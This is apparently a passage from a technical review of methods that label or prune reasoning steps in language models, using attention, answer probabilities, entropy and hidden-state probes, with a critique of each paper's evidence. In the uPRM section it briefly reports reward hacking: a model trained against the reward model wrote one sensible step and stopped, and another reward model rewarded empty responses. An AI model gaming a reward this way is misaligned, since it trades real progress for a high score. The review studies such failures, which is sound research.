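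The underlying reward is 0 for a wrong response and slightly less than 1 for a correct one, with a larger deduction the longer it is. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts. When all the rollouts are correct, the shorter ones have positive advantages and the longer ones negative. AttnPO adjusts the advantage step by step:

- If a correct response has a positive advantage, redundant steps receive only part of it. Essential steps receive all of it.
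- If a correct response has a negative advantage, essential steps receive 0. Redundant steps receive all of it.

Suppose that two steps of 40 tokens each receive total attention of 6 and 1.6 from the 200-token solution. For the smaller model, the rules work out as follows:

| | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| Total attention received | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Score (total / 40) | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Label at a threshold of 0.1 | Essential | Redundant |
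| Share of an advantage of +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Share of an advantage of −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

Step B gets 0.04 / 0.1 = 40% of the positive advantage. For the larger model, the researchers set a floor of one half, which raises its share to 70%. A redundant step in a short correct response therefore still gets a reward, but a smaller one.

If only half the rollouts were correct, the threshold would fall to 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, and Step B would count as essential with the same attention. Nie and colleagues lower the threshold deliberately, so that AttnPO cuts less on hard problems. Whether a step is labelled "redundant" therefore depends on the model's current success rate, and the label can change during training even if the text and the attention stay the same.

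The formula for the positive case, as printed, doesn't fit its description:

multiplier = (1 − floor) × p² × (score / threshold) + floor

It applies only after training step T × p, where T is the total number of training steps. As written, the cuts begin earliest on the hardest problems and never begin when p is 1, which would leave Step B with its full +0.05. Nie and colleagues say that this rule delays the cuts on harder problems, so they probably meant T × (1 − p). The factor p² also cancels the p² in the threshold, so the multiplier of a redundant step doesn't depend on difficulty, although they say that the factor weakens the cuts on hard problems. Anyone reproducing the method should check the released code.

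Wrong responses keep their original advantages throughout, because Nie and colleagues judged that labels for their steps would be too noisy. The steps that a wrong answer attends to most may be the ones that caused the error.

### How much the attention adds

The natural baseline is TLMRE, Arora and Zanette's length-penalty method, which supplies AttnPO's underlying reward but treats all steps alike. Nie and colleagues retrained it under the same conditions. The figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

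| | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.5 | 8,005 | 70.2 | 6,561 |
| TLMRE | 62.2 | 4,046 | 73.7 | 4,233 |
| AttnPO | 61.8 | 3,114 | 73.1 | 2,922 |

Compared with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, AttnPO gains 7.3 points in accuracy and uses 61% fewer tokens. But TLMRE gains 7.7 points without any step labels, so attention doesn't explain the accuracy gain. Attention seems to reduce length by a further 23%, while lowering accuracy by 0.4 points. On the larger model, the further reduction is 31% and accuracy is 0.6 points lower.

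A trainer could also shorten responses by increasing the length penalty. On the larger model, Nie and colleagues found that doubling the penalty without AttnPO shortened responses too aggressively and severely damaged accuracy. This suggests that aiming the penalty does help. They don't report the same comparison for the smaller model.

Nearly all the shortening comes from the rule for positive advantages. On the smaller model, that rule alone reduced the average length to 3,167 tokens, with accuracy at 60.5. Adding the rule that protects essential steps recovered 1.3 points of accuracy and left the length almost unchanged. Nie and colleagues don't report a version that applies both rules to randomly chosen steps, which would show how much the choice of heads matters.

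Outside mathematics, the smaller AttnPO model did better than TLMRE on programming problems (30.4 against 28.6) and on a broad multiple-choice test (50.6 against 48.4, with about half the tokens). It did worse on graduate-level science questions (36.4 against 39.2).

After training, the model also used phrases such as "Wait" far less often. That drop would be expected if AttnPO removed needless checking, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the segmentation isolates those phrases and the judges had instructions to call most re-checks redundant.

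The scores add very little computation because AttnPO computes them during a pass that the trainer already needs. The trainer runs each finished response through the model once to get its token probabilities.

### Checking each cut before using it

*ThoughtFold* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) relies less on attention. It uses attention to suggest which steps to remove, then tests whether the model can still reach the right answer without them.

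ThoughtFold starts from a correct response, splits it into steps at blank lines, and shortens it in two phases. The first phase uses binary search, not attention, to find the shortest opening portion of the reasoning from which the model can already answer correctly. This removes repetition at the end. The second phase removes steps from the middle. It scores each step by the average attention its tokens receive from the answer in the model's middle layer, then searches for the smallest share of top-scoring steps from which the model can still answer correctly.

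After each cut, the model writes four answers from the shortened reasoning, and ThoughtFold accepts the cut if at least three are correct. This test is fairly rough, because a cut that reduced the model's success rate to one half would still pass 31% of the time.

ThoughtFold turns the results into pairs of preferred and rejected reasoning. It marks the shorter version as preferred if that version works, and the longer one otherwise. Training then makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected text, though the steps that both versions share receive no signal from the comparison. After a successful cut, the model learns to avoid the removed steps and go straight to the step that came after them, while a failed cut teaches it not to make that jump. The model also receives ordinary GRPO training on the final answer at the same time.

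On a model with 7 billion parameters, ThoughtFold reduced the average length by 56%, from 10,234 tokens to 4,496, while accuracy rose from 64.6 to 67.4. An experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model shows how much of such gains comes from attention. The averages cover four mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 77.08 | 9,932 |
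| With cuts at the end only | 78.68 | 6,628 |
| With random cuts in the middle as well | 77.90 | 6,511 |
| With attention-based cuts in the middle as well | 79.00 | 5,874 |

Cutting the end accounts for 81% of the total reduction in length and doesn't require attention scores. In the second phase, choosing steps by attention gives a result 1.1 points higher and about 640 tokens shorter than choosing them at random. Compared with leaving the middle uncut, it adds 0.3 points and removes about 750 tokens.

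Liu and colleagues defend attention as a practical proxy, arguing that the model has some implicit awareness of which steps are useful. They cite earlier work in which a few steps received most of the attention during answering. They don't assume that attention captures every dependency, and they rely on the check to catch mistakes.

They also report that the choice of layer hardly matters. Attention from the first layer gave an accuracy of 78.72, the middle layer 79.00 and the last layer 78.85, with lengths within 40 tokens of one another. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it may also be a reason for caution. The first layer computes its queries and keys from individual tokens, before any attention has mixed in their context. Its attention weights can therefore reflect which words appear and where, but hardly which step the solution depended on. If those weights work almost as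 well, the labels may depend largely on wording and position, with the check removing the worst errors.

### Attention from the end-of-thinking token

Another group of methods scores each step by the attention it receives from the special token that ends the reasoning. *Think Clearly* (2025) found that this token often attends to sentences that open a line of reasoning or summarise key conclusions, and that the tokens it attends to least tend to form continuous chunks. *ThinkLess* (2025) found that attention was spread evenly over the reasoning in early layers and shifted towards the boundary tokens in deeper ones, and interpreted this as the model gradually compressing its reasoning towards the end.

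*CRISP* (Lan, Dai and Li, 2026) builds on the same interpretation. Its attention maps indicate that the final solution attends strongly to the end-of-thinking token and very little to the reasoning steps. It therefore scores each step by the attention the step receives from that token, summed over all heads and layers and divided by the step's length.

This seems to contradict AttnPO, which depends on the final solution attending directly to the steps. Both could be right, because Lan and colleagues averaged all the heads in each layer. A model of this size has hundreds of heads, and three that focus on the steps would barely show up in the average. A score that sums over all the heads, as CRISP's does, also includes the many heads that AttnPO found uninformative.

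To test the score, Lan and colleagues removed steps with high, low or randomly chosen scores and measured perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the final answer a lower probability. Perplexity rose sharply when they removed high-scoring steps, slightly when they removed low-scoring ones, and by an amount in between when they removed random ones. The random condition makes this test more informative than AttnPO's deletion test, and perplexity can show small losses that pass@32 would not. The test still doesn't separate the effect of a step's content from the effect of its position.

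CRISP uses the scores to rewrite whole traces. It goes through the steps in order, merging any that is very similar to the one before. Of the remaining steps, it deletes or rewrites each one in the bottom 20% by score, keeps or rewrites each one in the top 30%, and rewrites all the others. Where there is a choice, it picks the option that scores highest on the probability of the correct answer minus a small penalty for length. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then repairs the result using the original reasoning as a reference, and the smaller model trains on the repaired version.

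On a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the average length over three benchmarks from 2,971 tokens to 1,235, while average accuracy went from 83.6 to 83.9. Accuracy fell on two of the benchmarks and rose five points on the third, which has only 40 problems, so that gain equals two problems.

It's hard to say how much of this is due to attention. Without the repair step, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 70.6% instead of 84.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 57.6% instead of 75.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Lan and colleagues' results depend heavily on an outside model, although they criticise earlier methods for relying on such models to compress reasoning. They don't report results with random scores in place of the attention scores.

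### Removing more steps from easier problems

*Think Right* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses the end-of-thinking token, but prunes during reinforcement learning. Its method, TRAAC, first adds an instruction to the model's reasoning to stop and summarise all the key steps. It then averages the attention from the end-of-thinking token over all layers and heads. The instruction is meant to draw attention to the important steps, so the scores might differ in an ordinary response, which doesn't contain it.

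TRAAC removes the lowest-scoring steps. It aims to remove 60% of steps on easy questions, 40% on medium ones and 20% on hard ones, judging difficulty by how many of the model's eight rollouts are correct. It removes fewer when attention is spread more evenly across the steps, and none when attention is nearly uniform, because the scores are then little basis for choosing which steps to remove.

The model writes a new answer from each pruned trace. Training uses a random selection of original and pruned responses. The reward depends mainly on whether a response is correct and, if it is, on how short it is. As in ThoughtFold, a response with a bad cut tends to get a lower reward because its answer is wrong.

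For a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 39.8 to 48.2, and average length fell from 7,600 tokens to 4,800. Training with the correctness reward alone reached 46.5, with 6,100 tokens. Adding a length reward lowered accuracy to 44.5, and then adding attention-based pruning at a fixed rate brought it to 44.8. Adjusting the method to difficulty added the remaining 3.4 points.

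Singh and colleagues also replaced attention with other ways of choosing which steps to remove. Averaging their results over the three benchmarks they used for this comparison gives:

| Steps removed during training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (correctness reward only) | 56.0 | 6,400 |
| Random | 46.4 | 4,600 |
| Those the model was least confident about | 50.1 | 4,100 |
| Those with the least attention | 57.4 | 5,000 |

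The 11-point lead over random pruning is the largest effect of attention in any of these experiments, compared with 1.1 points in ThoughtFold. Most of that lead arises because random pruning lowers accuracy. Compared with no pruning, pruning by attention raises accuracy by 1.4 points and uses about a fifth fewer tokens. Responses were also longer than with the other two pruning methods, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

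The scores have some value without training. When Singh and colleagues pruned 40% of the steps from the original model's reasoning just before it answered, average accuracy on the same three benchmarks rose from 47.0 to 50.1. They don't report results for random pruning in that setting.

Finally, Singh and colleagues computed attention over the whole response, including the final answer, instead of from the end-of-thinking token. Accuracy on AIME competition problems fell to 2.3%, compared with 45.5% using the usual score. They conclude that the model can't reliably identify redundant steps without that token. This seems too strong, because AttnPO gets useful scores from the final solution by selecting a few heads. Random pruning achieved 29.5% on the same problems, so an uninformative score can't explain the drop. Either the whole-response score was worse than random, perhaps because pruning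 with it removed the steps that contained the answer, or the training failed for some other reason.

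## Labels from answer probabilities and entropy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including those it doesn't write. Researchers can therefore place an answer directly after a reasoning step and read the probability the model assigns to it, without generating the rest of the solution. They can also measure how uncertain the model was while it wrote the step. Both take far less compute than rollouts. The methods differ mainly in how much outside information they need, from the correct answer to none.

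### Comparing a right answer with wrong ones

If the correct answer is known, the simplest score for a step is the rise in that answer's probability. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, also subtract the rise in the probability of wrong answers. Their score is called contrastive pointwise mutual information, or CPMI. For a question q, a step s, the right answer A and wrong answers B:

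CPMI(s) = [log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − average over B of [log p(B | q, s) − log p(B | q)]

The earlier task was to add the numbers from 1 to 40. Suppose 800 is the only wrong answer, and a step raises the probability of the right answer, 820, from 0.10 to 0.40 and lowers that of 800 from 0.20 to 0.10. With natural logarithms, the step scores 1.39 + 0.69 = 2.08. A remark that the total has three digits might double both probabilities. It would score 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, although it made the right answer more likely.

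The subtraction is essential. Lee and colleagues measured how often a reward model trained on the labels ranks a correct step above a wrong one. It did so 41.9% of the time when the labels used only the right answer, which is below the 50% expected by chance, and 76.5% of the time when they used both terms.

In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model labelled 80,000 solutions using four wrong answers per question, and a 4-billion-parameter reward model was then trained on the labels. The table compares the results with those from rollout labels for the same solutions. ProcessBench tests whether a reward model finds the first wrong step. PRMBench covers nine kinds of flaw, such as redundancy and inconsistency. The MATH500 column gives accuracy when the reward model picks one of eight solutions.

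| Labels | ProcessBench | PRMBench | MATH500 | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, eight per step | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 | 100% |
| Rollouts, value plus advantage | 36.6 | 49.6 | 47.2 | 117% |
| CPMI | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 16% |
| Rollouts for the first step, then CPMI | 36.8 | 60.7 | 49.4 | 30% |

CPMI also generated 98% fewer tokens than ordinary rollout labelling. Its lead in finding errors is less certain. The method of Setlur and colleagues (second row), which adds a step's advantage to its value, does slightly better than CPMI on ProcessBench, so part of CPMI's lead over plain rollouts there may come from measuring the change each step makes. When Lee and colleagues trained the reward model to rank steps against one another, rollout labels beat CPMI labels on ProcessBench, 37.9 to 35.6, though CPMI stayed ahead on PRMBench.

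Of the four meanings, CPMI is closest to advantage, but it measures a step's value when the model has to answer immediately, whereas a rollout lets the model continue reasoning from the step first. If the model can't multiply 20 by 41 without writing it out, the pairing plan may hardly change the probability of 820, even though the solution depends on that plan. Lee and colleagues found that scores for early steps were noisy, so they tried rollouts for the first step.

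Using the known answer gives some protection against confident errors, because a step that leads the model firmly to 800 gets a negative score. But a remark that changes neither probability scores 0, whether it is true or false. If the model already knows the answer from the question alone, even a serious error may have little effect.

Lee and colleagues say that redundant steps score close to zero. The printed formula doesn't guarantee this, because the model's input is only the question and one step, without the earlier steps. A redundant step such as "Check: 41 × 20 = 820" reveals the answer on its own, so it should score highly. Both terms would have to include the earlier steps to measure what the check adds.

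### Questions with several right answers

CPMI compares probabilities for one fixed correct answer, which is a problem for tasks such as programming, where many different answers are correct. Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, sample many solutions, check their final answers automatically and use all of these answers for scoring:

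gain(y, i) = log p(y | question, steps 1 to i) − log p(y | question)

net information after step i = largest gain of any correct answer − largest gain of any wrong answer

The method, MCNIG, marks a step as wrong when this signal falls below a threshold. Unlike CPMI, MCNIG compares all the steps so far with the question alone, so its signal is closer to value than to advantage.

One of Royer and colleagues' examples asks for a database query that lists fiction podcasts. The solution ends in a valid query that differs from the reference. A score based only on the reference answer falls as the solution nears its end, while MCNIG labels the solution correctly.

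MCNIG also uses the strongest competing answer, whereas CPMI averages over several. Royer and colleagues tested how well the labels from each choice separated correct solutions from incorrect ones. Accuracy was 84.2% with the strongest answer and 69.2% with the average. This fits a result from Lee and colleagues, who got their best MATH500 accuracy with a single wrong answer.

The number of tokens MCNIG processes grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the number for full rollouts grows with the square of the steps. For a solution with 100 steps of 50 tokens and 30 candidate answers of five tokens, MCNIG processes the solution once and each answer at 101 positions, which comes to 5,000 + 101 × 150 = 20,150 tokens, plus the question. Eight rollouts per step would need 8 × 50 × 4,950 = 1.98 million. The MCNIG count leaves out the sampling of the candidate answers, which would add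 about 150,000 tokens if each came from a solution of the same length. In Royer and colleagues' comparison, where solutions were much shorter, MCNIG processed 110 million tokens and Math-Shepherd's rollout method 4.8 billion.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these labels scored 73.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 70.1 for a model trained on labels based on one reference answer. It averaged 62.3% over seven benchmarks when picking the best of several solutions. A model trained only on whether final answers were right averaged 62.1%, so the step labels barely helped on this task. They helped more on physics problems from outside the training data, where accuracy was 14.7% compared with 10.4%.

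Preparatory steps remain a problem. In one of Royer and colleagues' examples, the signal stays flat through a correct solution until it rises at the last step. The labels are still right, because a flat signal doesn't cross the threshold, but a trainer who used the changes in the signal as rewards would give the plan no credit.

### Step rewards from outcome labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, need to know only whether each finished solution is right. They train a language model so that the following reward is high for right solutions and low for wrong ones:

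R(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability the model being trained gives the whole solution y, π_ref(y) is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant set to 0.05.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, given everything before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the tokens can be grouped into steps:

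r(t) = β log [π(step t | earlier text) / π_ref(step t | earlier text)]

R(y) = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n)

The step rewards therefore add up exactly to the outcome reward. A step that is three times as probable under the trained model as under the reference gets a reward of 0.05 × log 3 ≈ 0.055.

This holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it doesn't show that the right steps get the credit. A second result connects the rewards to a step's value. Let Q(t) be the sum of the rewards up to step t. Yuan and colleagues prove that:

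Q(t) = β log [average of exp(R(y) / β)]

The average is over the continuations that the reference model might write after step t. Since exp(R(y) / β) equals π(y) / π_ref(y), averaging it over these continuations replaces their reference probabilities with their probabilities under π. Those probabilities add up to 1, which leaves only the ratio for the text up to step t.

Each step reward is thus a change in Q, which makes it a kind of advantage. Q gives much more weight to the best continuations than an ordinary average does. If half of the continuations have a reward of 0 and half have −1, the ordinary average is −0.5, while Q at β = 0.05 is −0.03. A position from which half the attempts fail then scores almost as well as one from which they all succeed, much as it would with the hard labels from rollouts. Yuan and colleagues prove that Q lies between the average and the maximum, and argue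 that this could reduce the errors of both soft and hard labels.

The researchers trained models on 33,000 mathematics questions with eight solutions each. These models were better at choosing among complete solutions than the researchers' own version of Math-Shepherd. Collecting the step labels for that version took 38.8 times as much compute as training a model on outcomes, and adding those labels brought no further improvement. However, choosing among complete solutions is a weak test of the step rewards, since only the overall ranking has to be right.

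The method can also reward errors. If a false remark is common in solutions that end correctly, the trained model may learn to make it more probable, because no label marks it as false. Necessary steps can also receive almost no reward if they are predictable. For example, once the plan is in place, both models may be nearly certain to write "20 × 41 = 820", so the ratio is close to 1 and the reward is close to 0.

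Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, use outcome labels to train a separate verifier. It reads a partial solution and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, which is the step's value. They then look for a large relative fall in this confidence:

relative change = (confidence after the step − confidence before it) / confidence before it

If the change is −0.5 or lower, AutoPSV marks an error and labels all later steps as incorrect too. The printed rule attaches the label to the step before the drop, so anyone reproducing the method should check the indexing. After training the verifier, Lu and colleagues can label solutions to questions without known answers.

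At a threshold of −0.5, the method detected calculation errors, where the two sides of an equation don't match, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.90. These errors are unusually clear, and other kinds may be harder to detect. The threshold applies to the relative change in the verifier's confidence, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.04 counts as an error but a fall from 0.90 to 0.50 doesn't. Confidence can also fall from 0.90 to 0.60, 0.40 and then 0.25 without any single step crossing the threshold. If the verifier finds an error convincing, its confidence won't fall.

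### Finding errors without labels or answers

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor correct answers. Their method, uPRM, relies on a language model's own judgement of each step. They instruct the model to mark steps with a plus or a minus, and read the probabilities of the two markers. To score the hypothesis that step j contains the first error, they put a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step j:

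score(j) = log p(minus after step j) + Σ log p(plus after step t), summing over all t < j

For a solution without errors, every step gets a plus. Suppose the probabilities of a plus after three steps are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6:

| First error | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 = 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | −0.46 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.11 | −2.23 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.16 | −1.82 |

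Step 2 has the highest score, so it is the most likely place for the first error. This label estimates correctness and doesn't depend on whether the solution recovers later.

uPRM extends the score to about 13 solutions at a time. It places them one after another with their proposed markers, so the model reads the earlier judgements as examples when it judges the next solution. A reward model then learns to propose error positions that give the whole batch a high score. This creates a loophole. If every solution has an error at step 1, or none has any errors, the next marker becomes easy to predict and the score rises regardless of the content. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore penalise batches in which more than about three quarters of the proposals are of these two kinds.

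With a 14-billion-parameter model, uPRM averaged 48 on the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with 37 when the same model scored solutions one at a time. uPRM differs from that baseline in having extra training as well as joint scores. On the hardest part, it found the exact first error in 34% of flawed solutions and marked 48% of sound ones as error-free. Its average is well below the 73.2 that Royer and colleagues reached with checked answers, although the models and training data also differ.

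When choosing the best of eight solutions, uPRM averaged 60.1, and a model trained in the same setting on human step labels averaged 60.0. But this test hardly distinguishes between the ten reward models compared. All of them, including two of Yuan and colleagues' type, scored between 60.0 and 60.8.

The results are more informative when uPRM is used to train another model. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 47.3 over three benchmarks after training with uPRM, compared with 43.2 after training with a reward for correct final answers. Gadetsky and colleagues also found that uPRM was harder to exploit than the reward model trained on human labels, which gave high rewards to empty responses. One 7-billion-parameter model eventually exploited uPRM by writing a single sensible step and stopping. The step contained no error, so the high score was reasonable as a judgement of correctness,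 but the model had made little progress towards an answer.

Confident errors are the main weakness of this approach. The language model can give a high probability to the plus label on a false step, and the method has no outside answer to check it against. Joint scoring may not help, because the model can make the same mistake consistently across a batch.

### Step entropy and removing predictable steps

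Another label that needs no answer comes from the model's entropy at each token:

entropy = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), summing over all possible next tokens w

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.08 bits. In *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) add up the entropies of a step's tokens to get its step entropy, and also define a version divided by the step's length. They use low entropy as a sign that the model doesn't need the step, so the label estimates whether the step is necessary.

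They prove that the information a step provides about the answer, given all the other steps, can't exceed the step's total entropy. If the earlier text already determines what the step will be, reading it adds no information. But a model may need to write out a result before it can use it. After "20 × 41 =", the number 820 may be almost certain, yet the model could still fail if someone removed it and made the model answer immediately. The bound applies to total entropy and doesn't directly apply to entropy divided by length.

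To test the label, Li and colleagues took 50 mathematics problems and replaced some steps in a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning with a placeholder. They then had the model write only the final answer. When they replaced the lowest-entropy steps first, accuracy stayed the same with up to 80% of the steps replaced. When they replaced random steps, accuracy began to fall at 40%. When they replaced the highest-entropy steps first, accuracy fell immediately, and beyond 40% it was lower than with no reasoning.

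The 80% figure exaggerates how much text the model could do without. The removed steps contained only about 40% of the tokens, so the remaining steps were on average six times as long. Removing 80% of steps at random would remove about 80% of the tokens, so the gap between the two conditions could come partly from the amount of text removed. A better control would match the number of tokens.

The results also varied more on standard benchmarks. Removing 80% of steps left the same model's accuracy on MATH-500 unchanged at 88.2%, but reduced it from 63.3% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, a difference of two problems out of 30. A 14-billion-parameter model lost 6.9 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 79.3% to 81.5%, but these percentages match 23 problems out of 29 and 22 out of 27, so the gain may only reflect a different number of counted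 problems.

Some benchmarks also require little of the written reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 92.4% on MATH-500 with its full reasoning, 91.8% with 80% of the steps removed and 88.5% with no reasoning. On AIME 2024, which is harder and so better shows the effect of removing steps, the scores were 79.1%, 74.1% and 62.1%.

Li and colleagues also tried removing the most predictable individual tokens, wherever they occurred. Accuracy dropped sharply once they had removed 20% of the tokens, whereas removing whole low-entropy steps preserved accuracy up to about 40%. They suggest that missing words and operators make the remaining steps hard for the model to follow.

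## Labels from hidden states

Token probabilities come from the end of the model's last layer. The hidden states behind them hold much more information, but each one is a list of several thousand numbers with no obvious meaning. To turn hidden states into step labels, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

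probability of the label = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state at the step. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the output matches known labels on example steps. If a simple probe predicts a variable accurately, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) takes this as evidence that the hidden states encode the variable in an easily accessible form.

A probe takes very little compute to run, because the model produces the hidden states anyway. But someone has to label the training steps first, and the probe learns to predict whatever those labels measure. A probe trained on judgements of correctness estimates whether a step is correct, and one trained on final outcomes estimates the step's value.

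### Labels from a judge

In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026) sampled three solutions to each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K and had a language model mark each step as right or wrong. The judge was either the same model that had written the solutions or DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger. They call the first option self-supervised, but both judges saw the correct answer, so the method still needs problems with known answers.

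The judge's instructions also mix several meanings of a label. The judge is told to look for redundant reasoning as well as errors, and to report errors that would prevent the solution from reaching the right answer. In the task of adding the numbers from 1 to 40, the judge might pass the false remark about 40 additions because it is harmless, but fail the redundant check at the end.

ReProbe comes in two versions. One reads the hidden states from all layers. The other reads the attention each token gives to the five tokens before it, together with the model's scores for its most likely next tokens. A single transformer layer processes the tokens of a step, and a small classifier turns the average of the layer's outputs into a probability that the step is right. The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters, and the language model doesn't change.

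Ni and colleagues tested how well the probes find wrong steps in solutions by Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, which are higher when more of the steps ranked as most suspicious are wrong. The 7-billion-parameter reward model is the strongest of the eight they compared.

| Method | Mathematics | Planning and general knowledge | All eight datasets |
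|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Best score without training | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Process reward model | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| ReProbe, attention and token scores, own labels | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 0.488 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, own labels | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

The probes score slightly below the reward model on mathematics and above it elsewhere, although both were trained only on mathematics. Part of that lead may come from the test labels, which DeepSeek-R1 supplied. The probes were trained on labels with the same mixed definition of a wrong step, but the reward model was not. The test labels seem reliable, since they agreed with human labels on 95% of PRM800K steps and on 87% to 99% of steps in the other datasets the researchers checked.

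The advantage is also less consistent on other models. On Qwen3-32B, which wrote its reasoning freely instead of in numbered steps, the probe scored 0.585 overall, lower than the best reward model's 0.613. On the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was better at finding wrong steps than any reward model (0.447 against 0.427). But when Ni and colleagues used it to pick the best of ten solutions, average accuracy was 60.6%, the same as choosing the solution with the highest probability, which needs no training.

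Replacing ReProbe with a linear probe on single tokens lowered the overall score on Qwen3-8B by 0.124, so a simple weighted sum doesn't capture all the useful information. A probe also works only with the model whose hidden states it was trained on, whereas a reward model can score text from any source. Ni and colleagues give the cost of labelling as about $200 per model in one place and more than $2,000 in another.

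### Labels copied from the final answer

STEP, the method in *Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), labels reasoning steps using only a program's check of the final answer, so it needs no judge. Every step in a solution gets the label 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A two-layer probe reads the last layer's hidden state at the blank line that ends each step. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe has about 2 million parameters.

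These labels are very noisy measures of correctness. If the only mistake in a 100-step solution is at step 60, the 59 correct steps before it count as wrong. Errors in a solution with a correct final answer count as right, much as GRPO rewards them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The labels make more sense as estimates of value. Each label is the result of a single rollout, the continuation the model actually wrote. If 30% of the solutions that pass through similar hidden states end correctly, then 30% of the labels for those states are 1, and the probe minimizes its error by outputting 0.30, the chance of success from that point. (Liang and colleagues weight the two classes differently, which changes the probe's output but not the ranking.) With enough solutions, the noise in individual labels averages out. But all the steps of a solution share one outcome, so Liang and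 colleagues' training set of 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect solutions contains only 10,000 outcomes.

STEP generates 64 solutions in parallel and discards the one with the lowest average score whenever the GPU runs out of memory. The remaining solutions vote on the answer, weighted by their scores. Compared with an ordinary majority vote, this reduced the time per problem by 45% to 70% on average. Most of that saving may have little to do with the probe, because discarding solutions at random would also have freed memory. In one case that Liang and colleagues break down, the time fell from 2,782 seconds to 1,024, and 1,526 of the 1,758 seconds saved had been spent waiting for memory.

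A better test of the probe keeps all 64 solutions and changes only their weights in the vote. On a 2025 mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.0% with equal weights, 67.5% with weights from a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, and 71.7% with weights from the probe. With 30 problems and four runs, these percentages correspond to 78, 81 and 86 correct answers out of 120.

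Liang and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same question, using only the first part of each. The probe ranked them better than the model's token confidence did. It can't have done this just by recognising hard questions, because both solutions answered the same question. But the result concerns whole solutions, and a probe could rank those well while scoring individual steps inaccurately.

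### Labels from pruning

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, take their labels from an intervention. They call a step important if the model can't reach the right answer once the step is gone. They worked with five models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and kept only correct traces on problems that the model usually failed without reasoning. They then pruned each trace:

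1. They split it into sentences and removed any that stated the answer or were enough to produce it on their own.
2. They kept the shortest opening portion from which the model could still answer. In this and every later test, at least four of five sampled answers had to be correct, and the shortened text had to remain fairly probable under the model.
3. They measured how strongly each step affected the probabilities of later steps, using gradients, which estimate the effect of a very small change to the input. Working back from the last step, they kept the steps with the most direct or indirect influence and labelled the rest removable.
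4. They tried to delete the remaining steps one by one, starting with the least influential, and reversed any deletion that made the trace fail the test. The survivors got the label "important".

Nikankin and colleagues did not label the steps deleted in the last stage, because they wanted only the two extremes. The steps that remained after that stage made up 18% to 31% of the opening portion, depending on the model and dataset.

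The order of deletion affects the labels. If a trace states the pairing plan twice, either statement can be deleted but not both, so the one that remains is labelled important. Deleting steps in random order left a core only about 2.5 percentage points larger on average, and a smaller one on one model and dataset. A trace may therefore have several sets of steps that are each enough for the answer.

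The probe's input combines the hidden states from all layers, averaged over a step's tokens. It predicted the labels with 80% to 84% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A hidden state contains nothing from later text, so the probe predicts a step's label before the model has written the later steps that will use that step. Without the preceding text, accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points lower.

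Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the whole trace, reached 60% at most. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that text alone is probably not enough. But the comparison is uneven because the probe, unlike Gemini, was trained on labelled steps. Gemini's instructions also defined a sentence as removable if later sentences remain logically supported without it. A model can often do without a logically necessary step by working it out without writing it down, so Gemini's task may have differed from the probe's.

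Circularity is a risk because the gradients and the hidden states come from the same model. Nikankin and colleagues therefore trained probes on labels from random-order deletion, which doesn't use gradients. Accuracy was still 75% to 83%. With completely random labels, it fell to 50%, as expected when labels carry no information.

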